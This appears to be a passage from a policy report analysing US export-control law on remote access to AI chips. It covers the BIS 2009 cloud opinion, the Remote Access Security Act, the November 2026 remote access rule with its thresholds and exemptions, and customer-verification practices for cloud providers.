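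BIS has used its power to withdraw approvals in the older programme. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) announced that SK hynix's Chinese subsidiary would lose its approval at the end of that year. The company had four months to prepare and could not move its factory. Data-centre operators faced a similar risk, because BIS could withdraw national approval if either government ended their arrangement, even if the operator had done nothing wrong. Lenders would have had to consider this risk before financing a building meant to last for decades.

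The programme would also, arguably, have entrenched a few large cloud companies. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for a small company as for a large one, and companies that already sold cloud services to US agencies had done some of the work. The share limits made universal approval most valuable to companies with hundreds of thousands of chips. Outside the partner countries, BIS also allowed approved companies to store the weights of the most advanced closed models only in data centres owned or operated by a company from the United States or a partner country. A Malaysian company with national approval, 300,000 H100s and excellent security could not have run the best American models in its own data centre without bringing in a foreign operator, while an American competitor in Malaysia could have offered them.

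In the scheme's defence, the market was already concentrated, since few companies can afford even 40,000 H100s. Smaller companies still had the small-order exception, ordinary licences and, in partner countries, licence-free purchases. National approval would also have let an Indian or Emirati company grow far beyond its country's default limit. Having fewer operators also benefits security, because BIS can inspect ten companies more thoroughly than a thousand.

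This reply works fairly well for the size limits and the security conditions, but not for the restriction on weights, which depended on nationality and couldn't be removed by spending more on security. The objection applies more strongly to the 2026 arrangements than to the programme they replaced. All eight American companies on the Emirati list are very large, and a smaller competitor wanting to join has no published standard to meet. In Malaysia, even a small American cloud provider has an advantage over every local one, however secure the local provider's data centre is.

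## Whether export law covers renting a chip

From 2009 until November 2026, BIS's published position was that export law does not cover renting a chip. Licences and advance approvals both depend on a shipment that BIS can refuse, but a new customer can start using an installed chip without any shipment.

### The 2009 opinion and its exceptions

In October 2008 BIS received an inquiry about companies that had begun to sell computing capacity over the internet. BIS (2009) replied that such a provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", so the export regulations do not cover the service. BIS added that the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, and would not normally count as the exporter if a foreign customer took away controlled data.

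BIS made several exceptions:

- A provider that sent the customer software or technical instructions that were not publicly available could be exporting those.
- American providers still needed a licence for any service that they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere.
- Some computers had left the United States on condition that nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, did not use them, even over a network. That condition still applied if a cloud provider owned the computer, unless its system pooled so many machines that nobody could tell which one a customer was using.

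The exception for exported computers shows that even in 2009, BIS thought it could restrict a machine's remote use as a condition of allowing its export.

Two later opinions extended the same reasoning. In 2011, BIS decided that cloud providers did not need export licences for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS found that software is not exported when customers use it online without downloading it.

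These letters addressed particular facts, and Latham & Watkins stress that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud. The industry relied on them much more broadly. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), cloud companies have built their compliance systems on this understanding for nearly twenty years.

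### Chips in Malaysia and chips in Virginia

The main US statute here, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, doesn't mention renting. According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), it lets the president control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items (goods, software and technology), and certain activities of US persons, including American citizens and companies.

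The effect of that omission depends on where the chip is. Getting a chip to Johor requires an export, so BIS can refuse the shipment or attach conditions about who will use the chip. BIS can also treat some later changes of use as in-country transfers. If a company in Shenzhen rents a chip in Virginia, the chip stays in the United States, so there is no export, re-export or transfer for BIS to license.

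| | Chip in Malaysia | Chip in Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone exported the chip? | Yes | No |
| Remote access rule of November 2026 | Covers large rentals to restricted-country companies | Does not apply |
| Controls on US persons | Apply only if an American takes part in the service | Apply to the American provider |
| Remote Access Security Act, if it passes | BIS could require a licence for the rental | BIS could require a licence for the rental |

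The November rule would not stop a Chinese company that can no longer rent 1,000 H100s in Johor from renting them in Virginia. This is a strange result for a security policy, although the US government has other ways to influence an American provider, including Treasury sanctions.

The controls on US persons are the oldest way for BIS to regulate a service directly. In its comment on the October 2023 chip rule, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said BIS would have to rely on such controls to restrict cloud access under its existing powers. But the controls apply only to particular uses, such as weapons and military intelligence. They also don't cover a Singaporean provider that employs no Americans, the kind of company that runs the Johor data centre.

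### Narrowing the gap abroad

When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it also published a policy statement about training AI models for companies from restricted countries. According to Mondaq, the statement covers suppliers that ship chips to a cloud provider, providers that change how they use chips they already have, and Americans who provide supporting services. Each could need a licence if they knew the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

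Training a model for a Chinese company was not in itself a violation. Mondaq's account treats it as a warning sign, which obliges the supplier to ask more questions before going ahead. BIS also told foreign companies that it might blacklist them if they trained models that could support those military uses. This was a fairly cautious step legally, since BIS was applying existing weapons controls, and it did little about ordinary commercial rentals.

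A year later BIS returned to the headquarters test of 2023. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule had moved this test into a worldwide licence requirement, which BIS then declined to enforce. According to Crowell & Moring, this left it unclear whether the test had been suspended too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, states that the test had remained in force, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Germany still needed a licence to receive the chips.

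That guidance dealt with who receives chips and did not mention renting. BIS added that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide" data-centre operators who were otherwise following the rules to stop using or servicing their chips.

In November 2026 BIS went much further. The 2023 test covers chips "for an entity" based in a restricted country, which most companies had taken to mean the recipient. In the introduction to its remote access rule, BIS wrote that the requirement had never been so limited. Holland & Knight quote its two examples of other companies that chips could be "for":

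- a restricted-country company that buys the chips, directly or indirectly
- a restricted-country company that is the data centre's "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than 50% of its total compute.

If the Shenzhen retailer had rented 1,100 of the 2,000 H100s in Johor, BIS would now hold that the exporter had needed a licence, provided the exporter knew about the arrangement. At 900 chips, the retailer would be below the 50% threshold. Because the test measures a customer's share of a data centre, it does not reflect the amount of computing power very well. A customer renting 60 of a data centre's 100 chips is above the threshold, while one renting 40,000 of 100,000 is below it. For future cases, the new rule sets a fixed threshold equal to about 760 H100s, which would cover the larger customer.

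### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, since 2024. The House of Representatives passed an early version that September, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

The bill would add remote access to the activities that the 2018 statute lets the government control. Under the House text, remote access means that a foreign person uses an item under US jurisdiction over a network from a different location. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Baker McKenzie infers from this condition that the bill might not cover some cloud services.

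The House text covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Negligence is a lower standard than knowledge, which most of BIS's rules about users and uses require. The bill would also cover the chip in Virginia, because items under US jurisdiction include everything located in the United States.

The bill would not by itself ban any rental. BIS would still have to write regulations specifying which items and customers needed a licence, and it could write them narrowly or broadly.

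A Senate version, which the Republican Dave McCormick and the Democrat Ron Wyden introduced in December 2025, is narrower:

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Persons from China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Access to what | Any item under US export jurisdiction | Items on BIS's control list |
| Through what | Any network connection, including cloud services | Cloud infrastructure services |

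The Senate's list of countries is also much shorter than the one BIS uses for the headquarters test. A company from Belarus, for example, is a restricted-country company under BIS's rules, but the Senate bill would not cover it. According to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the bill's examples of dangerous uses include surveillance that undermines human rights and training models for automated cyber attacks.

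#### What counts as a cloud service

The US standards agency NIST divides cloud computing into three kinds. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents processors and storage and installs its own software. With platform as a service, the provider manages the machines and supplies tools for building or running programs. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished application, such as online email or a chatbot.

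The Senate bill covers only infrastructure. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that this is too narrow. A Chinese developer that can't rent bare machines could upload its training data to a managed platform and train much the same model on the same chips. IAPS recommends that the bill also cover platforms, and that it specifically name services for training and running AI models.

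The House definition also appears to cover finished software, which could give BIS power over who may use American AI models as well as who may rent chips. In 2026 the Secretary of Commerce wrote to the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals. The letter was unclear on whether using a model over the internet counted as an export if the weights stayed in the United States, but Anthropic shut off access.

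IAPS accepts that power over software could go too far, but it doesn't think Congress should necessarily leave it out. It argues that if Congress set out what BIS can and cannot control, officials would have less reason to stretch powers meant for other purposes. That argument depends on Congress writing the limits carefully, and the House text mostly leaves them to BIS. The platform definition therefore seems the safer choice for a bill about chips.

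#### Where the bill stands

The Senate had not passed the bill by early December 2026. Freshfields had suggested in July that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved adding three other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment to the defence bill. The Remote Access Security Act was not among the three that Eastland named. Unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it and win another House vote.

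### Whether BIS needed a new statute

WilmerHale report that BIS had advocated passing the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. BIS then issued the remote access rule without the Act. In announcing the rule, BIS (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale take as a sign of disagreement within the government.

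The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) starts its legal case from its power to require a licence for an export because of what the recipient will do with the item. That power is hard to dispute, and BIS has used it for decades to control goods that could help build weapons. BIS has also restricted remote use through licence conditions on hardware. According to Mondaq, licences for chips going to the Middle East usually forbid companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries to use them, in person or over a network. In January 2026, BIS made customer checks against unauthorised remote access a condition of licences for certain chips going to China.

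If those conditions are lawful, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can probably also refuse to let new chips go to a data centre if it expects the data centre to serve Chinese companies. This is what BIS means by calling the new control a "logical extension" of its existing ones. The rule requires a licence for the shipment because of the planned rental.

BIS also wants to control chips that reached a data centre lawfully and only later began serving restricted-country companies, but this rests on a more contestable premise. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as an in-country transfer, even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original shipment. The existing rules partly support this, since they already count some changes of use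 as transfers.

But it isn't obvious that the use of the chips has changed. The Singaporean provider in Johor ran the same cloud business before and after the Shenzhen retailer became a customer, and BIS said in a 2009 opinion that a cloud customer receives no item. BIS can answer that training a model for a Chinese company is a different use from training one for a Malaysian bank, whoever holds the chip. A court could accept that, though it would mean that a provider can carry out a transfer by signing up a customer.

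Data centres that were already serving restricted-country companies before the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. BIS needs another legal premise for this requirement, because there may be no new shipment and no change of use. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. The stated penalty is that a data centre without one may "face future export restrictions". That suggests BIS's practical power comes from its control over the data centre's next delivery of chips, even if its authority over the existing service is doubtful.

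Critics can argue that this amounts to regulating a service. BIS measures how much computing power a provider sells and to whom, and both the provider and the customer may be foreign. Congress gave BIS control over items and over certain activities of Americans. On this view, neither power covers a foreign company selling computing time to another foreign company. When introducing the bill, Senator McCormick said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for this kind of access.

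This evidence counts against BIS but isn't conclusive. American courts usually give little weight to bills that Congress hasn't passed, and one senator's view in 2025 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. Supporters of the bill have also described it in different ways. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the bill "makes it clear" that export control law covers cloud computing, which could mean that the law already did. BIS might also have wanted the bill because it would cover American data centres, which the November rule can't. But American courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024, so BIS would have to persuade a judge that its reading is the best one.

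The rule's legal basis is therefore probably strong for new shipments, weaker for later changes of use, and weakest for services that were already running. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that BIS has narrowed its older position considerably but has not abandoned it.

### Applying the 2026 reading to 2023

BIS's reading of "for an entity" also applies to shipments that companies made up to three years earlier. BIS says that companies that broke the requirement should report themselves. National Law Review (2026) mocks the idea that a ban had existed since 2023 without the industry noticing, and Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past data centres "significant but contestable".

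The reading has some support. "For" is broader than "to", and if a developer fills a building with chips to serve a single Chinese tenant, most people would say the chips are for that tenant. BIS also warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations.

It is much harder to argue that companies should have known about the 50% line. The words "for an entity" contain no percentage, and BIS still had the 2009 opinion on its published list in May 2026. Its May 2025 statement focused on weapons and military intelligence, an odd emphasis if BIS already thought many ordinary commercial rentals required a licence.

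Nvidia seems to have thought that the main legal risk lay in the future. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* cites a CNBC report that the company had spent months warning customers about what the Remote Access Security Act might do. Nvidia also said it would not sell to customers who rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. BIS used the same figure in a rule released a day before the report appeared, so it's unclear whether Nvidia chose it independently.

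A company that served a large Chinese customer in 2024 must now decide whether to report itself to BIS for conduct it believed was legal. Staying silent could make matters worse if BIS investigates later. The company would have a reasonable defence, because American courts can reject a penalty when an agency gave no fair warning of how it read its own rule. But few companies that need BIS's approval to get more chips will want to test that defence.

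No company appears to have sued over the rule by early December 2026, about two weeks after it took effect. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the text. A lawsuit would also be harder than usual because the 2018 statute exempts BIS's export controls from the ordinary procedures for challenging an agency's decisions in court. A challenger would probably have to argue that BIS had acted outside its powers altogether or violated the Constitution.

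## How the November 2026 remote access rule works

The remote access rule has bound suppliers and data centres since 19 November 2026, whatever a court may later decide about the Bureau of Industry and Security's authority to issue it. Its main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad that provides more than a set amount of computing power to restricted-country companies. Citing an executive order, the Bureau writes "super intelligence" throughout the rule instead of "artificial intelligence", but it means ordinary AI. The same document also contains the five-country licences and new restrictions on chip factories.

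### What sets off the licence requirement

A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips, or servers containing them, are going to a data centre that provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP "to or for" restricted-country companies. The requirement also covers related software and technology.

The rule applies equally to data centres in every foreign country. A site in Frankfurt with a large enough Chinese customer needs a licence for its next servers, just as one in Johor does. WilmerHale points out that the rule has no exception for sites that US companies operate abroad. An American cloud provider can ship 20,000 H100s to Malaysia under the exemption from the five-country licences, but it needs a remote access licence if it plans to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai.

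BIS also ruled out some of the usual exemptions from needing a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, a foreign company that builds controlled American chips into its own servers and knows of the restricted use can't rely on the usual allowance for products with little US content. The general licence exceptions don't apply unless BIS provides otherwise. National Law Review explains that BIS can also tell a company that it needs a licence for particular items if BIS sees an unacceptable risk that those items will end up serving restricted-country companies. The requirement then applies regardless of what the supplier knew.

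### Twelve million TPP in chips

The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so reaching the 12,000,000 threshold takes about 760 chips (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800), or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, has a published speed of about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying by 16 gives 36,000 TPP, so the 334th chip crosses the threshold (12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333.3).

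BIS gives no conversions of its own. The National Law Review worked them out for common hardware:

| Hardware | TPP of each | Number needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The new rule can affect sites far smaller than those BIS warned exporters about in May 2025. According to the National Law Review, BIS told them then to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Ninety-five H100 servers need only about 1 megawatt, and five racks fit in one short row of a server room.

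The threshold applies only to computing power that restricted-country companies can use, so a German cloud provider with 50,000 H100s and no such customers is far below it. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and compares it with the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, which allowed more than twice as much. However, that exception limited how much an owner could buy each year.

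The threshold allows customers a fair amount of computing power. A customer running 757 H100s at 40% of peak speed could complete 10^25 operations, enough to train a large model, in just over a year. BIS says it wants to deny these companies enough computing power to train or run advanced AI. A customer just below the threshold could still do both, though it would train models more slowly than the leading developers do.

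TPP measures speed, so the threshold as worded does not depend on how long the chips are rented. A company that rents 700 H100s for three years is below the threshold, even though it gets more than 190 times as much computing done as a company that exceeds it by renting 2,000 for a weekend.

The B300 has a higher TPP than the B200 because it is faster on 4-bit numbers, but the two chips are about equally fast on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. A customer that trains in 8-bit or 16-bit numbers therefore gets about a third less useful work out of 12 million TPP if it rents B300s instead of B200s.

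### Sites that work as one

A provider can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between buildings. BIS adds up the access that restricted-country companies get across "linked data centres", which are separate sites networked to operate as a unified whole. The link can be digital, so the sites could be in different countries.

It's less clear how closely the sites must work together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes linked sites as sharing resources, balancing workloads *and* replicating data, as does Morrison Foerster. Katten puts "or" before the last item. Under Katten's wording, two sites that only keep backup copies of each other's files might count as linked, which would cover a large part of the cloud industry. The words "as a unified whole" fit the "and" reading better. Morrison Foerster suggests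 that companies with several sites consider separating the machines that serve restricted-country customers from the rest.

The test adds up the computing power at linked sites, not everything a customer rents from different suppliers. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated providers without exceeding the threshold at any of them. Training a single model across all five would be slow because the chips would have to exchange corrections over long distances, and connecting the sites to do this might make them count as linked. Running a finished model doesn't require the sites to communicate, so the company could do that at all five without exceeding the threshold.

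### What a supplier has to find out

A chip supplier usually does not know who rents from its customers, so BIS expects it to ask. To show that it lacked knowledge of a restricted use, a supplier must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of those customers. According to the National Law Review, BIS also wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

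If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a restricted use. The supplier must then either resolve the doubt before shipping or apply for a licence. This goes further than the general duty to look into warning signs.

Being unable to answer has the same effect as refusing. If national privacy law forbids a provider to identify its customers, it could find that no supplier will sell to it without a licence, even if all those customers are local hospitals. A supplier can try to rebut the presumption with evidence from company registers or an independent auditor, but that takes time and BIS may not find it sufficient. BIS was more lenient in October 2024, when it let data centres applying for advance approval leave out customers' names if a law prevented disclosure.

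As BIS summarises it, the trigger depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but suppliers must also collect information about ownership and control by individuals. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the trigger more broadly, as including companies that people in China own or control. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" to include control.

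The difference matters for a start-up in Singapore whose majority owner is a founder living in Shenzhen. It is a restricted-country company on Jones Day's reading but not on the narrower one, because its headquarters are in Singapore and it has no parent company. On either reading, a supplier that learns of the founder has been warned, and will probably want BIS's view before it ships.

### Customers of customers

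The words "to or for" extend the rule to middlemen. In the rule's introduction, BIS explains that a data centre can be serving a restricted-country company even when its direct customer is from elsewhere, if that customer trains AI models for the restricted-country company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it.

The Singaporean software firm in Johor is this kind of middleman because it trains models for the retailer in Shenzhen, so the cloud provider has to ask the firm about its clients. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centres to need new contract terms for this, and their customers may need new terms with their own clients.

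Training a model to order fairly clearly counts as "providing models", but the phrase could cover much more. Suppose a French company rents 2,000 H100s in Paris to run a chatbot, and a Chinese carmaker buys a few hundred subscriptions for its engineers. Under a literal reading, the data centre is giving 31.7 million TPP to a customer that provides AI models to a restricted-country company. BIS probably didn't mean to count all 2,000 chips. Counting only the computing power that serves the carmaker would make more sense, but the French company would then have to work out the carmaker's share on machines that switch between users many times a second.

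### Chips that are already installed

The control also covers chips already in place, because BIS counts a change to a restricted use as an in-country transfer. The Singaporean provider in Johor would need a licence before it gave a Chinese AI developer access to more than 12 million TPP, even if its chips had arrived years earlier, before it planned to serve such a customer.

Suppliers that ship covered chips without a licence may have to include a notice to the recipient. According to Jones Day, the notice must state that providing more than 12 million TPP to restricted-country companies requires a licence, and that the party using or transferring the chips for this purpose must obtain it. An operator that received this notice would find it hard to claim later that it didn't know about the requirement.

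Where several companies share a data centre, it may be unclear which one has to apply. BIS names the owner, the operator "or other party making the transfer". In Johor, the Japanese leasing company owns the servers, but the Singaporean provider signs up the customers. The provider is the more natural applicant because it is the one changing how the servers are used. The leasing company still has reason to care, because it could lose a tenant or face a violation involving its own machines.

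### Three invented data centres

The first data centre is in Warsaw and has 5,000 H100s. The Polish subsidiary of a Shenzhen carmaker rents 600 of them, which comes to 9.5 million TPP. That is below the threshold, so neither the data centre nor its suppliers need a licence, although the suppliers still have to ask about the data centre's customers.

Then an unrelated Chinese company rents another 200 chips in Warsaw, worth 3.2 million TPP. Neither customer is above the threshold alone, but together they have 12.7 million TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule is unclear on whether to add them together. The rule uses the plural "companies", which suggests adding them. A cautious operator would do so, because otherwise a data centre could serve fifty Chinese customers with 700 chips each without reaching the threshold.

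The second provider has sites in Dublin and Frankfurt. A Chinese games studio rents 400 H100s in Dublin (6.3 million TPP) and 200 B200s in Frankfurt (7.2 million). The provider's software moves jobs between the two sites and keeps the studio's data at both, so the sites are linked. Their combined total is 13.5 million TPP, so the provider needs a licence even though neither site exceeds the threshold by itself. If it ran the two as separate businesses, with no shared workloads or data, it would not need one.

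In the third case, a Finnish drug company rents 1,000 H100s in Helsinki, which total 15.8 million TPP. In March 2027 a group based in Shanghai buys the company. The staff, software and research stay the same, but the company's ultimate parent is now headquartered in China. Once the data centre's operator knows about the sale, it needs a licence to keep providing the full service. Alternatively, the operator could suspend the customer or limit it to 757 chips. The supplier that shipped the servers did not breach the control, which depends on what the supplier knew at the time. It would need a licence for the next delivery if the service continued unchanged.

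A smaller deal would be harder to judge. If a Beijing fund bought 30% of the Finnish company, the operator should find the stake in its checks, but the company's headquarters would not change, and its ultimate parent probably wouldn't either. The operator would have to decide whether the stake gave the fund control.

### The exemption for recommender systems

No licence is needed for computing power that restricted-country companies use only for "commercial recommender systems". These are tools that exclusively rank, filter or suggest products, services or content to users, such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media site. BIS exempts them because it says they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption applies only if the arrangement is reported to BIS, which WilmerHale says is the exporter's responsibility.

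Under this exemption, the retailer in Shenzhen, whose models recommend products to shoppers, can have more than 12 million TPP without a licence if it uses the chips in Johor only for that purpose and BIS receives the report. The exemption may remove the licence requirement for a large share of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

BIS excludes systems that generate new content. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering any system that incorporates a generative model. The difference could matter a great deal, because some newer recommenders use the same type of model as a chatbot to predict which item a user will choose next. These recommenders produce a ranking rather than new content, so WilmerHale's description would not exclude them, but Legal 500's might.

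The word "exclusively" creates another difficulty, because training anything else on the chips, even occasionally, would end the exemption. A retailer would have reason to do this at night, when demand for recommendations drops and training another model is the most economical use of idle chips. It is also unclear whether a data centre can serve both exempt and ordinary customers. WilmerHale writes that the data centre must provide computing power only for a recommender, whereas Holland & Knight applies the condition to the computing power in question. Holland & Knight's version is more practical, since few large data centres have only one kind of customer.

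The older headquarters test could still apply to an exempt customer that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. That test is in a different section of the regulations from the recommender exemption, and it isn't clear that the exemption applies to it. A careful supplier would want an answer from BIS before relying on the exemption.

### Licences and deadlines

BIS will review applications case by case, but it has not said which factors it will consider, as it has for the five-country licences. A data centre operator in Frankfurt therefore can't tell whether BIS will give most weight to the customer, the purpose, the number of chips or the security of the building.

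Case-by-case review is still milder than the policy on shipping the newest chips to China. BIS presumes refusal if a Chinese company wants B200s delivered to Shanghai, but it might let the same company rent 1,000 of them in Frankfurt. One possible justification is that BIS can later pressure the Frankfurt data centre by withholding its next chips, but BIS hasn't given this as its reason.

Data centres that were already serving restricted-country companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The firm stresses that they must hold the licence by then, not merely have applied for it. An operator that applies in December could therefore still have to suspend a customer in February if BIS has not finished its review.

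The 90-day grace period applies only to continuing an existing service. A data centre that takes on a Chinese customer above the threshold in January gets no grace period. On the plain wording, a data centre already serving such a customer gets none for new chips either, because the licence requirement for shipments began on 19 November. The only exception for shipments is for chips already on their way that day, which can arrive under the old rules if they do so within 30 days.

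Companies can send BIS comments on the rule, but they have to comply in the meantime. Greenberg Traurig and Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) give the comment deadline as 18 January 2027, while Morrison Foerster gives 19 January. Sixty days from publication is the 18th, a federal holiday, so the later date is probably right. BIS would then have about four weeks to act on the comments before existing providers reach their own deadline.

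### What the text leaves open

The 90-day provision applies to data centres that supply a "significant" volume of computing power, but BIS doesn't define that word in the provision. WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million TPP threshold, and Jones Day assumes it does. That is the natural reading, since no other figure in the rule would fit. But without a definition, a data centre that rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company, which is below that threshold, might still have to act before February.

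According to WilmerHale, BIS also does not define "remote access", a term in the rule's title. This matters most for shared clouds. A Chinese customer might be able to use up to 1,000 H100s through its account, but have 500 reserved and use 300 on an average day. Only the first figure is above the threshold. BIS's phrase "providing access to" could support counting the chips the customer is able to use, but a provider could reasonably argue for counting those the customer has reserved.

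Chips in the United States need no licence under the rule, even though BIS describes the data centres as being "wherever located". Those chips have not been exported, and the National Law Review points out that the note on customer information refers to a "foreign data center". The case is harder if a provider gives a Chinese customer access to 500 H100s in Virginia and 500 in Toronto through one linked system, because BIS might count the Virginia chips when deciding whether the provider needs a licence for those in Toronto.

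The text also contains two drafting errors, neither of which changes what a company has to do. BIS tells existing providers to obtain a licence "with 90 days" of the effective date, where it must mean "within". It also writes that the rule will "undermine the ability of" companies "from using" advanced chips, where "from using" should be "to use".

BIS does not appear to have corrected the rule's text or published further guidance on it by early December 2026. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the version BIS released in November.

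## How cloud providers can check their customers

A chip supplier can comply with the remote access rule only if the data centre operator it ships to knows who its own customers are. The operator finds this out through a customer check, also called know-your-customer or KYC, a practice that banks developed to catch money launderers. The operator has to work out who is really renting the chips, which is usually the harder part, and then whether they are allowed to.

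### The steps of a check

Suppose the Singaporean cloud provider in Johor gets a request for 1,000 H100s from a firm it has never dealt with. It first identifies the company that will sign the contract. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule for American cloud companies, would have required providers to collect each customer's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, source of payment and the internet addresses it used to log in. Providers would then have checked foreign customers' details against documents or other evidence until they could form a "reasonable belief" about who each customer was.

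The provider then looks for the people who own or control the customer. The 2024 proposal covered anyone who exercised substantial control over a customer, or who owned or controlled at least 25% of it. Suppose an investor in Beijing owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 40% of the new customer. Multiplying the two gives the investor an indirect stake of 24%, just under the threshold. But if the investor controls the holding company, they arguably control its whole 40% stake, so the provider should still count the investor. For the headquarters test, the provider also has to find the customer's ultimate parent company.

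Once it has the names, the provider compares them with US government lists, above all the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled items. This takes seconds, but it only finds names already on the lists. A Shanghai company, for example, may not be on any list but still be a restricted-country company.

Next the provider asks what the chips are for, who will benefit from the work and how much computing power it needs. A customer can easily lie, so the provider has to compare the answers with everything else it knows. A ten-person firm with no record of AI work should be able to explain why it wants 1,000 chips. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns that a signed statement from the customer can't by itself outweigh other signs of a violation. BIS's May 2025 list of warning signs includes a cloud provider that cannot affirm that its users are headquartered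 outside China.

Few customers justify this much work, so the provider needs a threshold of computing power above which it checks more closely. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) suggests using such a threshold to trigger compliance audits. The remote access rule's threshold of about 760 H100s is too high for this purpose, because several Chinese customers can each stay below it but exceed it together. Checking a customer near that size costs little compared with the revenue. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, that many H100s would bring in about $13 million a year, enough to pay for many hours of legal review.

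The provider also has to keep records of what it found and how it resolved any discrepancies. The 2024 proposal set a minimum of two years after the customer closed or last used the account. According to the National Law Review, since November 2026 BIS has also expected chip suppliers to keep records of a data centre's checks, and it presumes that a supplier knows of a restricted use if the data centre won't answer.

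Finally, the provider has to report what the law requires and repeat the check when something changes. A firm that passed the check in January can have a Chinese parent company by March, or a customer that began with 100 chips can grow to 1,000. Legal 500 lists a change of use after installation among the questions companies now have to consider.

### From hackers to AI developers

The US government first wanted these checks because of hacking. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security later explained that hackers were renting American servers for short periods and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. Some rented through foreign resellers, which might not record who their customers were.

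Janet Egan and Lennart Heim then applied the idea to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They argued that controlling rented compute could be more precise than controlling chip sales, since a provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut it off at any time. They wanted the US government to set a compute threshold that would change with the technology and affect only developers of the most advanced models. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers, while the government would build up the staff to run the scheme and would persuade other countries to join. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues added that providers could help to verify what AI developers told regulators and enforce rules by withdrawing service.

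In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to add two requirements to the planned cloud rule. American providers would have to make their foreign resellers check customers too, and would have to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model that could be used in cyber attacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put both into the January 2024 proposal. Each report would have included the customer's identifying details and confirmed that the training run existed. BIS left the model size threshold for a later notice. An American provider with evidence that a foreign reseller wasn't doing its checks would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

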